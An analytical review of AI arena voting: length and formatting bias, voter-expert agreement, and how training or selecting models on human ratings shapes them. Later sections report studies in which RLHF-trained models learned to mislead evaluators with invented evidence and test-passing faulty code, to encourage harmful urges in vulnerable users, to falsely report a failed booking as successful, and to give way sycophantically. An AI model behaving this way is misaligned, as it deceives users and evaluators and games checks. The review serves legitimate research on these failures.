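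The longer reply won only 51% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that length bias was negligible. But the instructions asked for one to three sentences, and the median difference in length was just three tokens, so even raters who strongly preferred longer replies would have had little difference to notice. The study also had no comparison group that voted without giving reasons, and the replies could not be judged factually right or wrong. Giving reasons could have had a large effect on length bias or none.

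The annotators slightly preferred the second reply, choosing it 44% of the time and the first 39%. Unless the second replies happened to be better, writing reasons did not remove this bias.

### How often voters agree with experts

The Arena test by Chiang and colleagues shows that voters could recognise the stronger model, but gives only slight evidence that they could tell which answer was better in a given pair. Defenders of public votes usually point to agreement with experts, and here graduate students who checked facts agreed with the original voters in 73 to 83% of cases. But GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its two opponents, winning 76 to 81% of the original votes and 83 to 89% of the students'. Ignoring ties, two groups that chose it that often would agree in roughly 67 to 75% of cases even if their choices on particular questions were unrelated.

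The same explanation partly accounts for the students' high agreement with one another. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of their disagreements to prompts with no true answer, where one could argue for either reply.

Miroyan and colleagues ran a similar check on 100 votes in Search Arena. Excluding ties, three experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Miroyan and colleagues do not regard the other 32% as mistakes, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. An expert can tell which answer is factually correct but may not know that the user wanted a quick summary.

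Surge AI, which sells human ratings and other data to AI developers, was much more critical of Arena votes. It reviewed 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. Surge has a commercial interest in persuading developers that free public votes are poor. It does not explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them or whether a tie could count as a disagreement.

Surge's 52% disagreement rate could depend heavily on how it treated ties. The annotators in *Social Arena* had nearly the same four options as Arena's voters, and their published agreement rates imply that two of them judging the same pair disagreed about 43% of the time, even with training and written guidelines. Wu and Aji note that in earlier research, AI judges and crowdworkers agreed about 80% of the time when ties and inconsistent judgements were excluded, and about 60% when they were included. If Surge counted ties, its 52% is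 only somewhat worse than these results. If it excluded ties and drew the votes at random, Arena's voters did no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 68% in Search Arena. Surge would also have found a high rate if it had chosen votes that already looked doubtful.

Surge describes two of the votes, and both appear to be reversals. In one, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the voter could have caught the error with a calculator. Surge says the wrong answer won because it looked more confident, but the vote does not record the reason. Surge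 also says that voters decide in two seconds, but it reports no measurements. Two chosen examples show that reversals happen on Arena, but not how often.

### Correctness and style in one regression

A more direct test would add correctness to the style-control regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz + δc))

Here a, b and γ mean the same as before, and z is a difference in style, such as length. The new term c is 1 if only answer A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The coefficient δ (delta) measures how strongly voters favor a correct answer. Between equally strong models, a wrong answer beats a right one more often than not if its advantage in style, γz, is greater than δ. If δ were 0.5, for example, and the length coefficient were Arena's 2024 value of 0.249, the wrong answer would have to be about two standard deviations longer.

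Nobody appears to have published this regression for Arena votes on answers of known correctness. Wu and Aji's experiment comes closest because it separates the effects of errors and length, but it used paid crowdworkers and artificial errors. Sharma's regression on Anthropic's preference data included truthfulness, agreement and tone, but the truthfulness labels came from GPT-4.

Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much different kinds of error lower a rating. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten types of error, and another group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most. Factual errors also lowered them, but by much less. The estimate for factual errors probably understates how much people care about errors they notice, because the people who gave the ratings may have missed errors the first group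 reported. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and inconsistent reports weaken any measured link between errors and ratings.

Most other regressions include only style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. The estimated advantage of bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when the regression also included length and language features such as vocabulary variety. Lists had no significant effect. The full regression matched the voter's choice in 64.2% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 63.5% it matched with formatting alone. The correctness of individual answers could explain some of the choices it failed to predict, but so could personal taste and chance.

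Accounting for how much content an answer contains does not account for whether it is correct, and the effect on the apparent preference for length varies between datasets. In the *SciArena* votes, that preference disappeared once Hou and colleagues accounted for how much unique material each answer contained. In the ResearchQA votes, they estimated that length still had an effect of 21.4 percentage points on the win rate, and they found no significant effect of content.

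The data for a better test already exist. The Arena votes that Jung and colleagues sorted include 2,773 on mathematics problems with a definite solution. Researchers could mark both answers to each problem, add the result to the regression and estimate δ. But voters can often check the working in mathematics, so researchers could infer little from the estimate about votes on history or medicine.

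### Human ratings and benchmark scores

If voters reward correctness, models that do well on tests with known answers should also get high ratings. There seems to be no recent published correlation between such tests and Arena's scores, but *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between progress on benchmarks and human ratings across ten models in a much smaller arena. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

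Human ratings correlated most strongly with WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85), benchmarks in which a language model judges chat answers. Such judges can favor length and formatting, as people do, so their agreement with voters is weak evidence of accuracy. The correlations were slightly lower for SciCode (0.82), a test of scientific programming, and GPQA (0.77), a set of difficult science questions with known answers.

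Length predicted the ratings about as well as the benchmarks did. The correlation between a model's median answer length and its rating was 0.78, and the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the lengths differed. The better models may have written longer answers, in which case ten models are too few to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

Controlling for style reduced the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the ten models from 365 points to 208, but left the ratings' correlation with benchmark progress almost unchanged, at 0.72. If style had been lifting weak models above strong ones, controlling for it should have raised the correlation. In this arena, the models that gained most from style were probably also among the more capable, so style exaggerated the differences between models without changing their order much.

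## Is a preference for polished style a legitimate value or an error?

A voter who picks the better organised of two equally correct answers has not obviously made a mistake, since the voter may have wanted clear headings and a friendly tone. But those features may also have made the answer look more reliable than it was. Critics of preference ratings tend to treat the influence of style as a bias, while defenders treat it as part of quality.

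### The two arguments

The argument that a vote for style is legitimate runs as follows:

1. Users are the best judges of what serves them.
2. Structure, warmth and detail save users effort and help them understand.
3. A vote for a well-presented answer is therefore a vote for a better answer.

The argument that it is an error starts from the purpose of asking:

1. People who ask a question want a right answer.
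2. When they can't check an answer, they take good style as a sign that it is right.
3. A vote that style has swayed therefore misreports what they want.

Both arguments can apply to the same vote. A reader may find a bulleted answer easier to follow and also trust it more than they should. In that case, the total effect of polish on the vote has two parts:

effect of polish = v + k × r

Here v is how much the voter values polish for itself, r is how much the voter values a right answer, and k is how much polish raises the voter's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. As an invented example, suppose v is 20 Arena points, r is 200 points, and k is 15 percentage points. Polish then adds 20 + 0.15 × 200, or 50 points, of which 20 come from a real preference and 30 from a mistaken belief. Votes reveal only the total, so the same 50 points could also come almost entirely from either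 source.

### Revealed and informed preferences

The claim that users are the best judges resembles the economic idea of *revealed preference*, that people's choices show what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a choice alone doesn't show the reasons behind it. They point out that "preference" can mean a tendency to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better overall. A voter might like the livelier of two answers and still judge, on reflection, that the duller one was better.

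Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options on separate values, such as accuracy and clarity, then weighs those values against each other, and then chooses. They mention correctness and brevity in maths homework as values that people can usually weigh against each other. On this model, a voter who knowingly prefers a slightly less accurate answer because it is much clearer has made a legitimate trade-off. A voter who thinks an answer is more accurate because it is neatly laid out has made a mistake in the evaluation step.

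This weakens the first premise of the argument for legitimacy. Users have authority over what they need, but they can be wrong about whether an answer meets that need. One remedy is to ask for their *informed preference*, meaning what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as only a partial solution, because people's values, and not only their knowledge, can change.

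Four questions help to separate value from error:

- Would the voter keep the preference after learning which answer is right?
- Does the feature help the voter understand the answer or act on it?
- Would the voter still endorse the choice a month later?
- Does the voter want the feature for itself or as a sign of something else?

### Choices by people who know the facts

Some people prefer a confident falsehood even when they know it is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), American crowdworkers repeatedly chose between two ChatGPT replies about recent events that the model did not know about. The instructions explained that one reply admitted this and the other gave false information. The workers preferred the false reply in 69.6% of 355 choices. In a repeat of the experiment, each worker then had to judge whether a sentence in the chosen reply was true,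 and wait 30 seconds after a wrong judgement. Workers still chose the false reply 68% of the time. Those who chose it judged the sentence correctly 85% of the time, so most seem to have understood what they had picked.

This result suggests that people sometimes approve of false answers even when they know the answers are false. It does not show that informed people prefer wrong answers to right ones, since neither reply contained the right answer. The workers also had no use for the information and earned 50 cents whichever reply they chose. When asked, they rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted that it didn't know.

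Two other experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues come closer to isolating a taste for neatness. Workers chose between an ordinary reply and a version that marked true statements in bold and underlined type and crossed out false ones in grey. They preferred the unmarked version 60% of the time, and several called it neater. This preference almost disappeared, falling to 51%, when workers knew they would have to judge a sentence afterwards and the marks became useful. Careless reading weakens the evidence, since workers who kept the marked version misjudged the sentence 26% of the time even though the marks showed the correct answer.

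Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collected ratings from the same people before and after they learned the facts. In a simulated shop, 200 people looked for a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution, by asking a chatbot about product information available only to the chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

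The experiment compared two versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, trained on feedback from an AI playing the role of a shopper. The AI judged one version before seeing how a purchase turned out and the other version afterwards. People at first rated the two almost equally on a five-point scale, at 3.74 and 3.69. Once they saw the outcomes, their rating of the version trained on feedback given before the outcome fell to 2.65, while the other version's rating stayed at 3.71. Many people's approval of the first version therefore depended on not knowing how their purchase would turn out.

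The two versions told shoppers different things, so the drop does not measure the effect of style. But an experimenter could use the same procedure to test style by showing voters a plain right answer and a polished wrong one, recording their votes, revealing which answer was right and asking them to vote again. Polish would count as a value to the extent that voters still chose the polished answer after learning it was wrong.

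### Does formatting help people understand?

The argument for legitimacy also depends on whether structure helps readers, and research on teaching materials suggests that it does, a little. *Signalling* means adding cues, such as arrows, colours or headings, that draw attention to important material without adding content. People can hold only a limited amount in mind, so a cue that shows what matters should leave them more capacity to understand it.

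Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention*, combined results from 32 articles with 3,597 participants. Cues improved memory of the material by 0.27 standard deviations and the ability to apply it by 0.34. An average learner with cues would score higher on memory than about 61% of learners without them. Cues also made the material feel slightly less demanding, by 0.11 standard deviations.

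Most of those studies used diagrams or animations, with cues such as arrows, colour coding or a spotlight effect. Only one of the 32 articles lists headings among its cues. A larger 2018 analysis of 103 studies, summarised in *What Wins a Vote?*, also found benefits. In that analysis, the effect did not depend on how much learners already knew, but *Is it not too redundant?*, a study of software tutorials, reports that several reviews found it did. If cues mainly help beginners, an expert voter has less reason to reward them.

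Nobody appears to have published a trial in which people read the same chatbot answer with and without Markdown and then took a test on it. In *MDEval*, Chen and colleagues state that Markdown makes text easier to process, but their experiment measured which formatting people preferred, not what they understood. Google researchers tested clearer wording on 4,563 people in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They gave each participant either an original text or an AI's simplified version, then asked comprehension questions, and concluded that such rewriting can make complex information easier to understand. That supports plain language, but it isn't evidence for bold type or bullet points.

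People can also prefer a layout that brings no measurable benefit. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), 65% of participants ranked AI notes in the margin of a document above a separate chat window, and many called the notes easier and more intuitive. Comprehension, time taken and reported workload did not differ significantly between the two. The study had about 26 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. People may also reasonably like a tool just because it is pleasant to use.

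Emphasis can mislead readers as well as help them. *ReLay* (2026) found that people understood summaries of medical research better overall when they could question a chatbot, but 13 of 50 participants scored lower than with a fixed summary. One of them had asked about two cough medicines, and the chatbot emphasized that the treatment was recommended for children over two. The participant chose that age group on a test question about safety problems, but the correct answer was children under two.

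Votes on the French government's arena give some indirect evidence that voters reward formatting where it is useful. *What Wins a Vote?* estimates that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 39% higher odds of winning for requests for advice and 35% for summaries, but had no clear effect for translations, which rarely have a key point to highlight. Code blocks helped in programming and slightly hurt in writing. But advice is also hard to check, so voters may rely more on appearance there. The task labels are also rough, because they came from keyword rules that left about a third of prompts unclassified.

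The same study provides weak evidence that voters want bold text as a sign of quality rather than for itself. In votes after a single question, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning, after controls for length and language. In votes after a longer conversation, the figure was only 3%. Bold text should make later answers just as easy to scan, but its value as a sign of quality should fall once a voter has seen how each model responds to corrections. The evidence is weak because users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different needs.

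### Endorsement a month later

Waiting a month gives the consequences of an answer time to appear. Someone who chose a cheerful, detailed plan for repairing a roof will know by then whether the roof still leaks. But users never discover some mistakes, and they give some good advice no credit because they never see the problem it prevented.

The user's preferences may also have changed in the meantime. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that preferences can adapt to people's surroundings, including addictive ones, and that the later preference is not necessarily better informed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which participants were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. It reports that AI emotional support shifted their preferences even when they had not chosen it. If a month with a chatbot makes people like its manner more,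 their later endorsement of that manner partly reflects exposure.

### Five hard cases

The tests don't always agree, and the same feature can pass in one answer and fail in another:

| Feature | What the reader gains | When preferring it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered list in a recipe | They can find their place while cooking | The tidy list makes a wrong quantity look reliable |
| Headings on a one-line answer | Nothing | The reader takes them as a sign of care |
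| Kind tone in bad news | The news is easier to bear and take in | The kindness blurs the news itself |
| Long answer with a needed warning | The warning | The reader would have liked padding just as much |
| Confident tone in first aid | They act without delay | The instruction is wrong |

A preference for numbered lists is the easiest to defend, because numbering makes steps easier to follow. A cook who knew that two recipes were equally good would still want the one with numbered steps. A heading above a single line of text has no such use. Liking how it looks is harmless, but a voter who takes it as a sign of more thorough work is mistaken.

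A kind tone is valuable in itself if the content stays the same. A user whose business plan will lose money may prefer to hear this gently, and can still act on it. If the chatbot instead says the plan "has real potential", the user doesn't get the information they needed, and would probably no longer approve of the answer after learning the truth. Not everyone values friendliness in every task, either. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in how helpful or natural people thought they were.

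The warning is harder to judge. Suppose someone asks how to clean a bathroom, and only the longer answer adds that mixing bleach with acidic cleaners produces a poisonous gas. The warning makes the answer better even if the reader finds it tiresome, so here a preference for the shorter answer could be the error. Asking the reader again a month later may not reveal the warning's value, because someone who never mixed the two will have noticed no benefit.

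A confident tone is useful in first aid but also risky. Someone with a burnt hand is better served by "Hold it under cool running water" than by three sentences of qualifications. An equally firm instruction to put butter on the burn would be harmful, and the person has no time to check it. They want a firm tone because it helps them act and because they take it as a sign that the speaker knows the answer. This preference is therefore safe only if the chatbot reserves that tone for answers that are very likely to be right.

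### How to read raw and controlled scores

Style control cannot settle the dispute, because it removes the whole effect of the chosen features. In the invented example above, it would remove all 50 points, whereas a correction for error alone would remove only the 30 that came from a mistaken belief.

Choosing which features to control for is also a judgement about what should count in a ranking. Li and colleagues write that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation", and mention that one could control for words associated with refusal. The adjusted score would estimate how models compare when they refuse equally often, so a model that refused too many reasonable requests would rise in the ranking. Such a score might interest a researcher, but most users would regard needless refusals as a real fault.

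Formatting is a less extreme case of the same problem. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model had its own formatting habits. ChatGPT tended to put key points in bold under headings, while Claude used simpler lists. A raw score estimates which model voters prefer when each writes in its usual way, and a controlled score estimates which they would prefer if the answers matched in length and formatting, as they rarely do in practice. Someone choosing a chatbot to use without changes may care more about the raw score, but a developer who can easily change the formatting may learn more from the controlled one.

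Controlling for style can change rankings a lot, but it does not seem to bring them closer to results on ability tests. On the French site, where style control is the default, switching it on in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. *What Wins a Vote?* compared its raw and controlled rankings with seven sets of capability scores. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. This fell to 0.74 after controlling for formatting, and to 0.66 after also controlling for length and language. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation slightly in all seven comparisons, but each difference could be due to chance. The study recommends that arenas publish both rankings and explain what the adjustment removes.

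Developers who remove length bias from reward models face the same choice. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing it, but concedes that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so a reward with no correlation with length may be the wrong goal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower target than "global length neutrality". Length should make no difference between equally correct answers, so that wordiness alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. The paper tests this on maths questions, where a correct answer can be cut to a minimum or expanded to several hundred words and remain correct. An arena could adopt the same standard, but only for prompts where someone has established which answer is right.

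## What happens when models are trained or selected on ratings

A cue that wins an answer only a few extra votes in a hundred can change most of what a model writes, because training on those votes adds the cue wherever it wins more of them. In 2023 and 2024 experiments on small models, answers became much longer or more convincing, but their accuracy barely changed. Newer studies of sycophancy have more mixed results. Training on preferences raised sycophancy sharply in one open model by one measure, but often made little difference or lowered it.

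### Why a small advantage grows

A developer can use ratings without retraining a model, by having it write several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-n* sampling. As an invented example, take a score that measures quality on a 100-point scale but also adds one point for every 50 words. The answers average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100 words, which is worth two points. Their quality has a standard deviation of only one point, because a model that doesn't know something usually gets it wrong every time. If length and quality vary independently and follow bell curves, the chosen answer differs from the average one as follows:

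| Answers to choose from | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 points | 92 words |
| 16 | 0.8 points | 158 words |
| 64 | 1.0 points | 210 words |

Length accounts for four-fifths of the gain in score because it varies more than quality does. If the developer then trains the model on the chosen answers and repeats the process, the next batch will start out longer and can grow again. Quality stops improving sooner than length does, because any model that can write one long answer can make all its answers long, but choosing among its answers can't add a fact that none of them contains.

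RLHF has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version, in which training finds the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is then

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β (beta) is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Suppose that agreeing with a user's mistake adds 0.25 to the reward, which is what a reward model would learn if raters preferred the agreeing answer 56% of the time. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would then agree 40% of the time with β at 4, and 75% with β at 10. A model that started at 0.1% would reach only 1.2% with β at 10. Such training therefore has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with users'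 mistakes.

By the same formula, training can also reduce sycophancy. If corrections earn more reward than agreement on average, light training makes corrections more common. Stronger training may undo this, because a few sycophantic answers with exceptionally high rewards can then outweigh the higher average reward for corrections. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards for agreeing and correcting often differed, and that these differences shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up.

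### Length in early RLHF experiments

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. The researchers trained versions of Llama-7B, a small Meta model, on three sets of preferences. They then grouped the answers by length, in bands 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each band, so that a large change in length could not explain any gain.

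| Preference data | Pairs where the longer answer was preferred | Average length before and after training, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions, human raters) | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions, website upvotes) | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations, machine-made preferences) | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

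WebGPT's raters had only a slight preference for longer answers, yet training on their choices more than doubled the average length. Part of the increase came from the reward model, which exaggerated the raters' preference. Among answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most of the pairs, and that the pairs they learned easily were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won.

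Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the original one in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the model trained with the ordinary reward (58%). The results on the other two datasets were just as close. AI judges made these comparisons in place of people, and they may favour length themselves. But length alone doesn't explain the wins. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

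Balancing the training data sometimes solved the problem. When Singhal and colleagues adjusted the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those of the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, after the same correction, the reward model was right on only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little from those ratings besides length.

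### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models can also favour unwarranted confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether the answer had originally been the better or the worse of a pair. A model trained on such a reward therefore earns a higher reward by claiming high confidence every time.

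This bias may be stronger in reward models than in people. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, explicit claims of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. But the two results are not directly comparable, because one concerns a numerical score at the end of an answer and the other concerns phrases such as "I'm certain".

### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

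Longer or more confident answers do not necessarily mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF made wrong answers harder for people to spot. The study used two small models, one that answered questions about long texts and one that wrote programs. Both tasks had known answers.

The question-answering model chose between two options and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it twice, using a reward model based on Arena votes the first time and a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments the second. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Their evaluators usually tested programs with a few simple inputs, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

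They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. A false approval is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
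|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have seen an improvement each time and might well have released the trained model.

When the reward was based on judgements of similar arguments, false approvals rose by 24 points but overall approval rose by only 6. Evaluators must therefore have accepted fewer of the right answers, unless the sample used to measure false approvals was unusual. That sample included only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

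After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong option. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the model wrote a faulty program both before and after training. The earlier program passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried, while the later program passed only 27% of the full set but every test the evaluators wrote.

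The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the evaluators had not become careless. Reinforcement learning alone was not to blame either, because accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct.

But the question-answering task was very hard to judge. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, and evaluators made errors on over 40% of the questions even when judging the model's answers from before training. With more time or easier questions, they might have caught more of the false arguments. They also judged one answer at a time, so the experiment does not show how often a wrong answer would beat a right one in a pairwise vote.

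### Training on simulated users

Unlike paid evaluators, a chatbot's users reveal a lot about themselves, and a model can learn to treat users differently based on what they reveal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Another AI played the users and rated Llama's replies. The researchers turned the best and worst ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals, trained Llama on them, and repeated the process.

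In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage them. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the users in the first setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with a description of the user, which might suggest that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Other differences in the descriptions worked as well.

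General tests often miss this kind of harm. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another AI judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip.

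Williams and colleagues argue, plausibly, that if a small group of users rewards such behaviour and the model can recognise them, training on everyone's feedback can harm that group. The developer might not notice, because replies to 2% of users have little effect on average satisfaction. The experiments do not show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers programmed the users to do so.

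### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Many researchers assume that it does, partly because Sharma and colleagues found that raters favoured answers matching the user's views. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three small open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The preference stage came after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The table shows how many percentage points the preference stage added to each sycophancy score or took away from it:

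| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validates the user or accepts their framing | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Scores rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In all nine, the model had reached at least 92% of its later score by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples probably matters more than the preference stage.

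Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3, one of the same models. They asked multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before the preference stage and 32% of the time after it. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly.

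Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to how OLMo 3's developers built about half of their preference data. They had a large model write every preferred answer and a tiny model write every rejected one, assuming the large model's answers would be better. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give way when a user objected. OLMo 3 learned to do the same, even though almost none of the preference pairs showed a user objecting to a fact. When the researchers trained it with the labels swapped, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

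For each model, the two studies found a change in the same direction on factual questions, but its size differed for OLMo 3. The sizes are hard to compare because the studies used different questions and objections. Yao and colleagues also cite some evidence of a more general effect, from a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy.

These results show that the effect of preference training depends on which answers the data favour, but they don't show what training on users' votes would do. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, AI models wrote most of the preference data, and either an AI judge or the models' relative size determined which answers were preferred. Human ratings may also have had some influence on the supervised examples, since models that had already been through preference training wrote many of them. Yang and colleagues mention this possibility but could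 not measure it.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can also shape a model for votes by choosing which version to enter on a leaderboard. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but it had entered a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, on Arena. According to press reports at the time, the experimental version ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena later tested it.

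In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and tightened its rules.

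The gap between the two versions suggests that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for voters. Style probably explains some of the gap, since the experimental version fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues controlled for length, formatting and tone. But neither the ranks nor Arena's statement shows which version was more accurate, so the experimental version may have been more pleasant to use without being less accurate.

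### Private testing

Later that month, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. They found 16 private versions from Meta on the image leaderboard, in addition to the 27 on the main one. They also counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

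When a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score may be high because voters prefer that version, because it was lucky in the votes it received, or both. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 versions will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 50 about 2.2. The gain therefore depends mainly on how widely the scores vary.

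Much of the disagreement with Arena is about how widely scores vary between the tested versions of a model. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from picking the best-scoring version. They put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures are inconsistent, since they imply standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of only about 5. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes.

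Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the site. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Those margins also overlap slightly, so some of the 38-point difference may have been luck.

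Arena's estimate seems to cover only luck, because Arena says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in, whereas a real difference in appeal would remain. Arena regards that as a benefit, since private tests help developers find their best models, and says any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". But the votes show only which version voters like best. If the versions differ mainly in length or tone, a developer may choose one that is no more accurate than the others, and new votes will not reveal this.

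Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many versions as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes.

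### Access to Arena's data

Private tests also give developers data, because a company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. Models whose developers also publish their training data and code received another 8.9%.

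Arena said the researchers had understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the two groups of open models in the researchers' figures add up to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers, and that large companies often have several of these models.

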